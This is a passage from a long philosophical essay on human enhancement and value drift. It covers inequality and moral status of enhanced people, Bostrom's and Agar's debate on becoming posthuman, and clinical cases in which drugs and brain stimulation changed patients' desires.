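Over four generations, or about a century, ordinary mixing would keep the gap well below the level of strong enhancement, but a closed group could come close to that level even with today's methods. Stronger methods could create such a gap in a single generation.

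Improvements in the technology would work against inherited advantage. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2019 that edited children would become obsolete, because those born later would have better edits. A poor family that gained access twenty years late might get a better version than the one a rich family had bought earlier. But this would help only families who eventually got access, and rich families could buy the newer version for their next generation too.

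Unenhanced people would also outnumber the enhanced for decades, even with the fastest possible uptake. In a democracy, they could vote for public funding or for laws that guaranteed them an income. Privilege doesn't seem to make people much less generous. PsyPost reports a meta-analysis in which people of higher social class behaved slightly more helpfully, with a correlation of 0.065. That correlation is too weak to rely on, so legal rights would protect unenhanced people's share better than the goodwill of the enhanced would.

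### Whether the enhanced could have higher moral status

Laws that protect everyone equally rest on the idea that all persons have the same moral status, meaning that their interests and rights deserve the same basic respect. Enhanced people might come to doubt this, since many humans already treat intelligence as a reason to put themselves above animals.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that enhanced people would not have a higher moral status than everyone else. In his view, any being that can understand and respond to moral reasons is a person, and doing this better does not make anyone more of a person. We already think a brilliant scientist has no greater right to life than anyone else. Buchanan still saw a danger. Societies deny children some rights because they judge them unable to make certain decisions, and enhanced people might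 judge everyone else the same way. Unenhanced people could then lose the right to run their own affairs while officially keeping equal moral status.

Nicholas Agar disagreed in *Why Is It Possible to Enhance Moral Status and Why Doing So Is Wrong?* (2013). Stones have no moral status, animals that can suffer have some, and persons have more. Agar thought this series probably continues to "post-persons", even if our own limits prevent us from describing what would set them apart. He considered this a reason not to create them. People sacrifice animals in medical research for the benefit of persons, and post-persons might be justified in sacrificing persons for a great enough benefit to themselves, whereas nobody loses if post-persons are never created.

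Two steps are weak evidence for a third, and Agar could not identify the capacity that would justify higher status. Buchanan's threshold is easier to defend because it rests on a capacity we can recognise. But enhanced people could act on a belief in their own superiority even without a sound argument for it. Benson-Tilsen adds that unenhanced people could lose standing without being mistreated, if they felt so helpless to influence the future that they stopped pressing for what they valued.

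In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, David Pearce doubts that friendliness towards a single species is a coherent goal for superintelligent minds. He thinks full intelligence would include understanding what other creatures experience, and that a mind with this understanding would have no more reason to favour humans over pigs than a fair person has to favour one race over another.

Understanding another creature's pain does not guarantee concern for it, since a torturer may understand it very well. Favouring one's own species may be unfair, but it is no more incoherent than favouring one's own children. If Pearce is nevertheless right about how enhanced people would think, unenhanced humans would probably be safe, because their suffering would count. Their share of resources would be less secure, since they would have to justify it against the needs of every other animal that can suffer.

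## How greater ability changes what people want

A large gain in ability could unintentionally change what people want, and how enhanced people treat others depends on what they want. A child who learns to read soon wants books, although nobody altered the child's desires directly. Many such changes are welcome, but value drift is worrying. It is a gradual change in what a person or population cares about that their earlier selves would not have endorsed. A singularity that caused value drift would fail the third test of friendliness, which is that people who change can endorse what they become.

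### How ability affects desire

People with greater ability can see more of the consequences of their choices. Someone who learns how compound interest works may want to save more. This changes how they want to pursue an aim, such as a comfortable old age, but not the aim itself.

Greater ability can also make old challenges too easy. Children enjoy noughts and crosses until they discover that two careful players always draw. They still want a challenge after that, but they look for it in other games.

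Greater ability also makes new activities possible, and these can give people new aims. A student who becomes able to follow advanced proofs, for example, may come to love mathematics for its own sake.

People compare themselves with those around them, and becoming more able can put them among more able peers. Herbert Marsh and Kit-Tai Hau reported in 2003, from data on 26 countries, that equally able pupils rated their own academic ability lower when their schoolmates were more able. An enhanced person who joined other enhanced people might want further enhancement just to keep up.

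When people change what they want because they see its consequences, they can usually endorse the change, because it serves aims they already had. But new activities and peers can replace those aims.

### Patience and risk

The best-measured link between ability and preferences concerns money. In *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) studied a representative sample of about 1,000 German adults. Participants took two 90-second tests. In one they matched symbols to digits, and in the other they named as many animals as they could. About half then chose between a 50% chance of €300 and a rising series of sure amounts. The rest chose between €100 now and larger sums in a year. Each participant had a one-in-seven chance of receiving the money, so they had a reason to choose what they preferred.

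The median participant would accept about €80 instead of the lottery, which was worth €150 on average. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the tests wanted about €12 more. The median participant also wanted a return of nearly 30% to wait a year, and people who scored one standard deviation higher wanted about 4 percentage points less. These links are modest. Ability had a correlation of 0.23 with willingness to take risks and 0.12 with patience, so it accounted for roughly 5% and 1.5% of the differences between people.

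The pattern also appears outside Germany. In a survey of nearly 80,000 people in 76 countries, those who rated themselves better at mathematics were more patient and more willing to take risks in almost every country. Moving from the bottom to the top of the 11-point scale was associated with an increase of 0.28 standard deviations in patience and 0.46 in risk-taking. People who rated themselves highly also reported more altruism and trust, but also more willingness to take revenge for unjust treatment. Self-rated mathematical skill is a poor substitute for a test, though, because some people rate themselves highly on any question, which would produce positive correlations between self-rated skill and every other trait.

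Even the German result on risk may not reflect preferences. Someone who doesn't mind risk should have kept choosing the lottery until the sure amount reached €150, about three-quarters of the way down the list. Most of the choices came before that point, so a careless mistake was more likely to make such a person look cautious than bold. If less able people make more mistakes, they will appear more risk-averse. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) gave a large sample of Danes lists that differed in the direction of this bias. The correlation between ability and risk aversion came out negative or positive depending on the list. In an earlier version of the paper, they found no significant link once they allowed for differences in how randomly people chose. Their work concerns risk, but the German test of patience used the same kind of list.

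Other research suggests that more able people tend to accept risks when the odds are in their favour and avoid those likely to harm them, rather than simply having a greater taste for risk. We would expect this if ability improved their judgement of consequences without changing their aims. Causation could also run the other way, since a patient child may study more and so do better on tests. Dohmen and colleagues consider it safest to read their results as correlations.

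### What extra schooling changed

Studies of laws that keep children at school longer provide better evidence of cause, as they did for schooling's effect on IQ. But schooling also provides knowledge, friends and access to different jobs, so these studies can show that education changes what people value, but not that intelligence does.

For example, Hungerman (2013), in *The Effect of Education on Religion*, found that an extra year of school made people in Canada 4 percentage points less likely to identify with any religion. He used changes in Canadian schooling laws and census records of 755,386 people. In American surveys, people with more schooling attend religious services more often, but this could be because sociable people are more likely both to stay in education and to join a congregation.

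The share of Canadians with no religion rose from 4% in 1971 to 16% in 2001, while average schooling in Hungerman's data rose by 1.9 years. If his estimate of 4 percentage points per extra year of schooling applied to everyone, schooling would explain 7.6 points of that 12-point rise (1.9 × 4). But the estimate comes from people who stayed in school only because the law required it, and others may respond differently.

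Religious affiliation also differs from belief. Mocan and Pogorelova's *Compulsory Schooling Laws and Formation of Beliefs* studied reforms in 11 European countries and found that extra schooling made people describe themselves as less religious, attend fewer services and pray less often. Prayer is often private, so the effect seems to extend beyond membership.

A devout 14-year-old might have seen this as a serious loss, while the same person at 40 might see it as the correction of a mistake. The experiments cannot settle which view is right, but they show that an ordinary, well-meant improvement in education can change some of people's deepest commitments, and that those people may not mind afterwards.

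The effect of education on family size depends on the country. Malawi, Uganda and Ethiopia introduced universal primary education in the mid-1990s, and women who got more schooling as a result wanted smaller families. In China, however, each extra year of education that women gained from the expansion of universities raised the number of children they had by 0.14, or 10%, partly because they wanted more, according to *The Positive Effect of Women’s Education on Fertility in Low-Fertility China*.

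Compulsory primary schooling in Vietnam seems to have weakened the preference for sons, though it left the average number of children about the same. *The evolution of birth-order-specific son preference and compulsory primary education* reports that women affected by the law were 3.1 percentage points less likely to have a boy as their first child, in a population where 55% of first children were boys, an unusually high share.

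Education evidently affects people's desires differently depending on what they wanted before and what their society offers them, so we could not predict enhanced people's desires from their ability alone.

Enhanced people's desires might also spread to others. *Forecasting Africa's fertility decline by female education groups* uses surveys of 1.03 million African women who had ever been married. Among those with no schooling, the ideal number of children was about seven in areas where few women were educated, but only about 4.5 where many were. Wealth and city life could explain some of the gap. If the example of educated neighbours explains even part of it, enhancement could also change the desires of people who were never enhanced.

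### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Schooling changes people within the ordinary human range, but Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, considers changes far beyond it. He defines a posthuman as a being whose health, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what anyone can now reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way.

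Part of Bostrom's argument is that people who already have an ability tend to want more of it. Someone with a gift for music usually works harder at music than someone with no ear for it. An extra $100 means little to a millionaire, but extra ability does not seem to lose value in this way. Bostrom thinks it would be strange if further gains stopped being valuable exactly at the present human limit.

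He admits that this rests on anecdote and personal observation. He also notes that some people may have become good at music because they cared about it more than most people from the start. Their enthusiasm would then be poor evidence of how an average listener would feel about gaining the same ability.

Bostrom also compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A man who has climbed the ridge tells them of plains, forests and a sea beyond it, and they could reasonably expect to find something valuable there. Likewise, we may be unable to want the best posthuman experiences because we cannot imagine them, just as a young child cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love. Bostrom accepts that the posthuman possibilities must also include terrible lives, and claims only that some of them are very good.

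A life can be good without being good for the person who would have to change to live it. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man, but if that man's memories and personality were replaced with Haydn's, he would cease to exist. Bostrom thinks people could become posthuman without ceasing to exist. The case is strongest if they choose each step freely, change gradually, and add abilities without giving up old ones. They would also still be able to use their old abilities at times, keep their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships, and see the change as part of their life story.

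Bostrom argues that growing up is also a radical change, yet nobody thinks it is bad for a child. Another objection is that a good life for a human has to be a human life, just as a clover would gain nothing by turning into a rhododendron. In Shores's (2009) summary, Bostrom replies that people, unlike plants, can have their own wishes about how to change, and that a farmer does not have to remain a farmer.

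### Agar's reply

Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences are valuable to members of one species but would not be to members of another. People who became posthuman might therefore lose much of what makes their present lives worth living, even if their new lives were excellent by posthuman standards.

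*Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) argues that much of the value of an activity depends on human limits. We admire a great marathon runner partly because we can imagine making the same effort with a similar body. We could not identify in the same way with a machine that covered the distance in ten minutes.

Agar also argues that being content after a change doesn't prove the change was good. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens replace people with duplicates who are perfectly satisfied. The originals still have good reason to resist, because they judge the change by what they value now. This is a problem for Bostrom's appeal to the judgement of people who already have an ability, because if gaining it changed their standards, their approval is partly a product of that change.

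### The music lover

Suppose a woman plays the viola in an amateur string quartet and loves Schubert. Over ten years, she enhances her hearing and memory far beyond the human range. She can now follow forty melodies at once and remember every performance she has ever heard. New composers write music for listeners like her, and she finds it more beautiful than anything she knew before.

She enjoys some of her old pleasures less. On a piano tuned in the usual way, a major third is about 14 hundredths of a semitone wider than the pure interval. Most listeners have learned to ignore this, but she might find that hard. Her friends' small pitch errors are now obvious to her. She knows every recording of the piece they are practising, and could learn her own part in a minute.

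Bostrom can reply that she could get back anything she has lost. If she can turn her hearing down for an evening, she can listen to Schubert as she used to. She still loves music, remembers her earlier life and chose every step. On his account, she has discovered goods that her earlier self would also have valued if she could have grasped them.

Agar's best answer concerns the quartet, where she valued the months of practice and the company of three friends who found the music as hard as she did. Turning her hearing down would bring back the old sound, but she still wouldn't need to practise. She could pretend to struggle, but she would know she was pretending.

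Bostrom's own description of becoming posthuman includes such a loss, in which someone stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends and finds new friends with interests that now seem more important. People do this without enhancement, and it can be a good change. But it is hard to reconcile with his condition that a person should keep many old relationships, which would become harder to meet as the gap in ability between friends grew.

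The comparison with growing up helps him less here, because children grow up together and join a world that adults have made for them. The first person to gain this kind of hearing would have no composers to write for her and no one to play with. Agar's objection would be much weaker if her whole quartet changed together. It would also be weaker if some of what she used to find difficult stayed difficult.

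Bostrom claims only that becoming posthuman could be good for people, and the example supports this claim if the change is gradual and shared. Agar is right that even if the result were excellent, she could lose things she now has good reason to protect. His objection is much weaker against strong enhancement of an average person, because moving from an IQ of 100 to 130 stays within the human range. It also applies differently to germline methods, since a child enhanced before birth has no earlier life to lose, and the estrangement would be between the child and the parents.

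### Whether a greater mind would run out of interests

An enhanced person might also become bored. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar problem in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), named after a play about a woman who has taken an elixir and remained 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could interest a person of her character has already happened to her, and she has become cold and indifferent. If her character changed enough for her to find new interests, Williams doubted that her earlier self would have reason to look forward to that future. A more powerful mind might exhaust its interests sooner.

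Bostrom considers what might have happened if Beethoven and Goethe had lived on in good health. They might have become rigid old men who talked only about the achievements of their youth, or they might have kept growing as artists. A person who grows could develop interests they did not have before.

*Complex Novelty* (2008) is part of Eliezer Yudkowsky's series of essays on what he calls fun theory. He argues that as a mind becomes more intelligent, it can take on problems it could not have understood before, so it has more worthwhile challenges. A mind that stays the same size might eventually run out of things it can learn, which he considers a reason to keep improving.

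The board game Go shows how quickly problems can become too large for a mind. Each of the 361 points on a standard board is empty, black or white, and adding a point triples the number of possible arrangements. A player who could examine a million times as many arrangements as before could examine every arrangement on a board with only 12 or 13 more points, because 3¹² is about 530,000 and 3¹³ is about 1.6 million.

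But a harder problem isn't always a more interesting one. Multiplying thousand-digit numbers is much harder than multiplying two-digit numbers, but no more fun. Yudkowsky accepts this, so he requires novelty to be complex, meaning that a new problem should teach something the old ones did not. Someone who has learned a general method for solving a Rubik's cube gains little from solving another one. Mathematics probably has an endless supply of new ideas, but it is less clear that friendship or music does. A person could have plenty of problems left and still miss the things that used to matter most.

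Yudkowsky also thinks boredom is useful because it pushes people to explore. He discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who is never bored because he altered his own mind to enjoy carving table legs. The character has made more than 160,000 of them, and few readers would envy him.

### When effort is no longer needed

Even an endless supply of problems might not give people a purpose if nobody needed them to solve any. Bostrom considers this in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology has solved the practical problems and machines do everything better than people. Losing paid work would be the smaller part of the change, because effort would have no practical point even in leisure. People could still exercise, study, shop and bring up children, but a pill could keep them fit, and a machine could choose their purchases and perhaps look after their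 children better.

Bostrom finds several things still worth wanting. People could feel great pleasure and have rich experiences, such as understanding something or appreciating beauty. They could do things for the sake of doing them. They could also set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole only by hitting it with a club. Some purposes would also come from other people and from traditions. If a friend wants you in particular to attend a wedding or keep a promise, nobody else can do it for you.

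Evidence about people who no longer need to work is limited. David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish lottery winners reduced their earnings only modestly, which suggests that most people do not stop working as soon as they can afford to work less. But the winners' work was still useful to somebody, and nobody has observed a society in which no one's work is useful.

Enhanced people leading a singularity would still have difficult work to do, at least at first. Unenhanced people would face Bostrom's problem sooner, because others could do almost everything better than they could. Comparative advantage would still let them sell their work, but they might find less meaning in it.

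Purposes that come from other people are the hardest for technology to make pointless. The violist's friends might want her at the quartet because she is their friend, even if a machine could play her part well. That purpose lasts only while they all want to play together, and they might stop wanting to if their abilities became very different.

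## What happens when desires can be edited

Doctors can already change what people want, though so far mostly by accident or to treat an illness. Some patients welcomed their new desires and others were ruined by them. Their cases are the best available evidence on whether people could approve of who they become.

### Dopamine drugs and gambling

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, which people need for movement and motivation. Drugs called dopamine agonists treat the symptoms by imitating dopamine. In some patients they also cause strong new urges to gamble, shop, eat or have sex, which doctors call impulse control disorders.

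Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they interviewed patients chosen at random during routine clinic visits, and a manufacturer supported the study. MDedge reported from Weintraub's conference presentation of early results that 17% of patients on a dopamine agonist had at least one of these impulse control disorders, compared with 7% of the other patients. Compulsive buying affected 7.2% of patients on an agonist and 2.9% of the others, and pathological gambling affected 3.5% and 1.6%, respectively.

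A French team followed 411 patients for an average of 3.3 years to see whether the urges began after patients started the drug, which a survey at one point in time cannot establish. Of the 260 who had no disorder at the start and used an agonist, 52% developed one, NEJM Clinician reports. The disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drug, which is good evidence that it caused them.

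Some patients did not endorse their new desires. Didier Jambart, a French father of two, sued GlaxoSmithKline after its drug left him addicted to gambling and sex, and in 2012 an appeal court awarded him €197,000. But these studies do not show how often patients like what the drug does to them. The German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* counts an urge as a disorder only if acting on it harms the patient or someone else, which excludes harmless new enthusiasms.

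### Electrodes and Johnny Cash

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery under the skin. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes "Mr. B.", a 59-year-old man who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. His surgeons put the electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Within six months, his symptom score fell from 33 to 8 out of 40.

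At about that time he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. For decades he had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs without caring much about music. He then bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he played almost nothing else without tiring of it. Whenever the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites without noticing that he was ignoring Cash.

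Mr. B. called himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version. He clearly endorsed the change, though he may have been thinking more of his recovery than of his taste in music. Mantione and colleagues suggest that he liked Cash because the songs suited his new confidence. This is only one case, but his old tastes returned whenever the current stopped, so the stimulation was probably responsible.

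Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes another patient, a 33-year-old German man with electrodes in the same region, who wanted more stimulation than his doctor would give him. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues reported his case in 2012. Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the man to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt, he rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at about 8. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared. At 5 volts, he felt an ecstasy that was almost out of control, and his anxiety rose to 7.

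They agreed on 3 volts, where both ratings were about normal. The next day the man asked for a higher setting so that he could be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their moods to rise and fall. The man gave in, but he later stopped coming to check-ups. His mood was fairly normal when he made the request, so it is hard to dismiss the request as a product of euphoria.

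In a 1986 case, doctors treated an American woman's chronic pain with an electrode in the thalamus and gave her a device that let her adjust the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days on it, neglecting her family and hygiene until she had an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. According to the report in the journal *Pain*, she sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

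### Weakening a craving

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that reduces appetite. Some people who took it for diabetes or obesity noticed that they had also lost interest in alcohol.

*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 48 adults, half of whom received a placebo. Over nine weeks, low doses of semaglutide moderately reduced weekly craving. Participants drank on as many days as before but less on those days. They also drank less in a laboratory session where they could have their favourite drink, though only 25 people provided complete data for that test.

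A larger 26-week trial in Copenhagen added semaglutide to cognitive behavioural therapy for 108 treatment-seeking people with alcohol use disorder and obesity, comparing it with a placebo (NIH, *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking*). The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with the placebo, according to HealthDay's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists May Be Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026). The difference is about four days a month.

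Other results are mixed. CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) reports less craving and fewer heavy drinking days among 50 adults in an eight-week trial of the tablet form. But Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial, says it missed its main target. An older drug of the same type, exenatide, had no overall effect on drinking in a trial covered by the review *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes*. Experts quoted by the Science Media Centre also said it was uncertain whether the benefits would last after people stopped taking the drug.

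The Copenhagen patients had asked for help to drink less, so they wanted a weaker craving. Hendershot and colleagues excluded anyone seeking treatment or trying to cut down. Their participants agreed to take the drug, but the trial measured how much they craved alcohol, not whether they were glad to crave it less.

### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of this difference in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Wanting a drink is a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a drink. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one a person acts on. He thought they were essential to being a person.

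Frankfurt illustrated this with three drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, not on his craving. Another is glad to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third, whom he called a wanton, acts on whichever desire is stronger and does not care which it is. A drug that removed the craving would free the unwilling addict, take away a desire the willing addict wants to keep, and make no difference that the wanton would care about.

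On this account, the Copenhagen patients resemble the unwilling addict, and semaglutide helped them act on the desire they already wanted to follow. The woman with the thalamic electrode also resembled him when she begged her family to keep the device from her, but the stimulation strengthened the desire she was trying to resist.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If a person's desires conflict, it is unclear why the higher one should count as what the person really wants, or why we should stop there instead of looking for a third-order desire. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. That may work for someone making up their mind today, but it is less reassuring if a drug or implant could also produce the decisive identification.

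The historian Yuval Noah Harari ends *Sapiens* by saying that people may soon be able to engineer their desires, so the real question is "What do we want to want?" Our desires normally help us decide how to use a technology. If the technology can change those desires, we need some other reason to choose one set over another. Second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, can provide that reason only as long as we don't edit them too.

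### Gandhi's pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a mind able to edit itself would normally protect its aims, which suggests that people would leave their most important desires alone. In his example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die and knows that he would kill some if he took the pill. He would be satisfied with the killings afterwards, but he has to decide based on the aims he has now.

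The argument rules out only edits that would make a person's present aims less likely to succeed. Someone who wants to be healthy still has good reason to take a pill that makes vegetables taste better. The argument also depends on people having fairly consistent aims and being able to foresee what an edit will do to them. Mr. B. agreed to surgery for his compulsions and had no reason to expect that it would change his taste in music.

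Small changes are harder to refuse than the pill. In *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to become 1% less reluctant to kill. Gandhi could save many lives with the money, and he would still be almost certain never to kill anyone, so he might accept. He would then mind murder slightly less, which would give him slightly less reason to refuse the next offer.

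Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a similar path to total contentment. Most people now find the idea of permanent bliss unappealing, but someone having a bad day might adjust their brain to feel a little better all the time. Permanent bliss would then seem less objectionable, so they might make another small adjustment, and then another. Eventually they could be perfectly satisfied and do only what they needed to survive. Sotala adds that people who held back would always be able to see others who were never unhappy, and find it hard not to envy them.

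There is little evidence on whether people would behave like this. The woman with the thalamic electrode did, but Synofzik's patient found 5 volts too much and settled for less. Specialists also disagree. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered stimulation for depression, told Nautilus that stimulating the reward system would produce "people who demand more and more current". The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates part of that system in depressed patients, said the worst effect he had seen from too much current was a tingling like that from too much coffee.

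### Twenty small steps

A simple calculation shows how far small changes can go. Suppose that a person edits their desires several times, and each edit keeps 95% of the original priorities that remain. After n edits the share left is

share kept = 0.95ⁿ

If a person keeps 95% of their current priorities with each edit, they have 77% of their original priorities after five edits, 60% after ten, and 36% after twenty. Each version may approve of the next because so little changes between them, but the first might be horrified by the last.

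The result depends on several assumptions:

- All priorities count equally.
- Each edit is as likely to remove one remaining priority as another.
- No priority comes back once it has gone.
- The person keeps accepting edits of the same size.

People might protect some priorities, such as love for their children. If no edit could touch half of the original priorities, and each edit kept 90% of what remained of the other half, the first edit would still remove 5% of the total. But after twenty edits the person would have 56% of the original priorities, instead of the 36% left if every edit removed 5% of all those remaining.

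Losing a priority isn't always bad, since it may be a prejudice or an addiction. The change counts as value drift only if the earlier self would not have endorsed it. Values also change without any editing, and people are bad at predicting how much. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues reported on studies of more than 19,000 people, in which adults of all ages thought they had changed a lot in the past decade but would change little in the next.

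Both arguments can be right about different people. Someone who foresees the whole series of edits, and can bind their later selves, has good reason to stop early, as Gandhi would, but this doesn't protect someone who considers only the next edit. In the example, a person who decided at the start to keep at least 80% of their original priorities would accept four edits and refuse the fifth, which would leave 77%. But they would have to keep comparing themselves with the first version, because every edit looks equally small when compared with the latest one.

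### Pearce's plan to raise everyone's well-being

Pearce wants people to edit their moods as well as their intelligence. He focuses on the hedonic set-point, the level of happiness a person tends to return to after good or bad events. He expects that parents will choose embryos with genetic variants that raise it, and that adults will later edit their own reward systems. He thinks people could eventually make unpleasant experience physically impossible by removing the biology that produces it.

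Since *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), Pearce has argued for what he calls gradients of well-being, in which people would still feel better at some times than at others but would never feel bad. Suppose someone rates a bad day at −5, an ordinary day at 1 and a good day at 6. An edit that added 10 to everything would make the ratings 5, 11 and 16. The order and the gaps would stay the same, so the person could keep the same preferences. In principle, Pearce's plan would therefore change people's aims less than Mr. B.'s electrodes changed his taste in music.

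Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is close to a natural example. Abdella Habib and colleagues reported in 2019 that she had unusual variants affecting FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. She had the lowest possible scores for anxiety and depression and had needed almost no painkillers after surgery. But she was also forgetful and often burned herself without noticing until she smelled her skin burning.

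Her burns illustrate the obvious objection that bad feelings are useful. Pearce can reply that a drop from great pleasure to mild pleasure could serve as a warning instead. That might work if the brain could register high enough levels of pleasure. But if it cannot register anything above 10, the three days in the example would feel like 5, 10 and 10, and the person could no longer tell a good day from an ordinary one.

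Robert Nozick (1974) raised a different worry. He imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked, and argued that most would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not merely feel as if they had. This is a strong objection to the end of Sotala's path, where people do almost nothing, but a weaker one to Pearce's proposal, in which happier people would still work, raise children and have friends.

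Contentment could also make people too tolerant of bad conditions. An employer might find it cheaper to raise workers' moods than their wages, and a dictator would clearly benefit from subjects who could not feel miserable. Pearce could answer that happy people are often energetic and generous. But people who could never feel bad would lose one of the main ways to notice their mistakes, which could include the decision to edit themselves.

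Embryos also cannot consent. Pearce points out that ordinary reproduction is already an unpoliced genetic experiment, and nobody chooses the set-point they are born with. That fairly answers anyone who objects to all selection. But a parent or government, unlike chance, might favor children who are easy to manage.

### Employers, states and rivals

Competition might pressure people to edit their desires. Suppose two equally good lawyers are competing for a promotion worth 10 points to each, so each expects 5 points. Either could edit herself to enjoy working eighty hours a week, a change that her current desires count as a loss of 2 points. If only one does so, she gets the promotion and ends with 8 points, while the other gets nothing. If both do, each expects 3 points instead of 5.

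Each lawyer does better by editing their desires, whatever the other does, yet both would have been better off if neither had. Ordinary overwork can have the same structure, but overworked people usually know they are tired and may campaign for shorter hours. The edited lawyers would enjoy their work and see no reason to campaign.

Sotala thinks this kind of competition could eventually remove most of what makes people human. He compares it to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman repeatedly moved viral RNA to fresh dishes containing everything it needed to copy itself. Shorter strands copied themselves faster, and after 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. In the same way, minds that gave up friendship, art and rest might outcompete those that kept them.

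The comparison is imperfect because only copying speed mattered in the dish. Human societies can reward other things, and laws on working hours already limit how far people can compete by giving up rest. But such laws are hard to enforce across borders, and a country might be reluctant to protect its citizens' desires from editing if it thought a rival was editing soldiers to be loyal and unafraid.

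States have tried to change desires by force. In 1952 a British court convicted Alan Turing of gross indecency for a relationship with a man, and he accepted hormone treatment to suppress his sexual desire in order to avoid prison. Pearce expects governments to try to restrict personal gene editing, and thinks some may run their own enhancement programmes. A ban could protect people from pressure to edit themselves, but the government that imposed it might then decide which desires its citizens should have.

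### Reversibility, delay and outside review

Being able to reverse an edit, by stopping semaglutide or switching off a stimulator, is a safeguard only for people who still want to reverse it. A better rule would make each edit expire unless the person renewed it, and would have them decide while the edit was switched off. Something like this happened by accident when the batteries in Mr. B.'s stimulator ran flat.

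Doctors have used the same idea deliberately. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator let him move but made him manic. Without it he was calm and clear-headed but bedridden. His doctors switched it off, judged him competent to decide, and asked what he wanted. He chose to have it on, even though that meant living in a psychiatric hospital. His choice is more convincing than a request made while he was manic would have been.

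Delay gives people time to notice side effects and consult others. Mr. B.'s new taste appeared about six months after surgery, so a waiting period of a few weeks would have ended before then. But delay alone would not prevent drift. Twenty edits would leave 36% of a person's original priorities whether the edits took twenty days or twenty years, unless somebody used the time to compare the latest priorities with the original ones.

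Outside reviewers could make that comparison. They should not have had the edit themselves or stand to gain from it, and they would need a record of what the person valued at the start. But reviewers have their own prejudices. A panel of respectable doctors and judges in 1952 might well have approved Turing's treatment. It is therefore safer to let reviewers delay or refuse an edit than to let them require one.

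None of these safeguards works well for germline methods. Parents cannot switch off a genetic variant in a grown child to find out what the child would have wanted without it.

### Whether edited approval counts

The third test of a human-friendly singularity is whether people who change can endorse what they become. Philosophers disagree about whether the endorsement must come before or after the change. David DeGrazia holds that a new trait is authentic if people identify with it afterwards and know how it came about, as do Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. In an earlier work, Merkel and colleagues held that people must approve of the change in advance.

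Relying on a person's approval before an edit gives too much power to an earlier self who may be ignorant or prejudiced. Approval after the edit is too easy to obtain if the edit itself can produce it. Agar raises the same objection to relying on the judgement of people who have already changed.

Approval is useful evidence only if the person might have withheld it. Suppose that half of all edits are good for people, and that people approve of 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If someone approves, the chance that the edit was good rises from 50% to

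0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If the edit also makes people approve of it, everyone approves of good and bad edits alike, so the chance that an edit was good stays at 50%. If an edit instead made people happier about everything, raising approval to 95% for good edits and 80% for bad ones, a person's approval would raise that chance only to 54%. Pearce's happier people might sincerely endorse their new lives, but their endorsement would be weak evidence that the edit was good.

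On this view, people's approval can still count even though upbringing and culture shape everyone's standards. Upbringing differs from an edit that leaves someone unable to reject it, because parents and teachers rarely control a child's mind well enough to guarantee agreement, and many people come to reject the values they grew up with.

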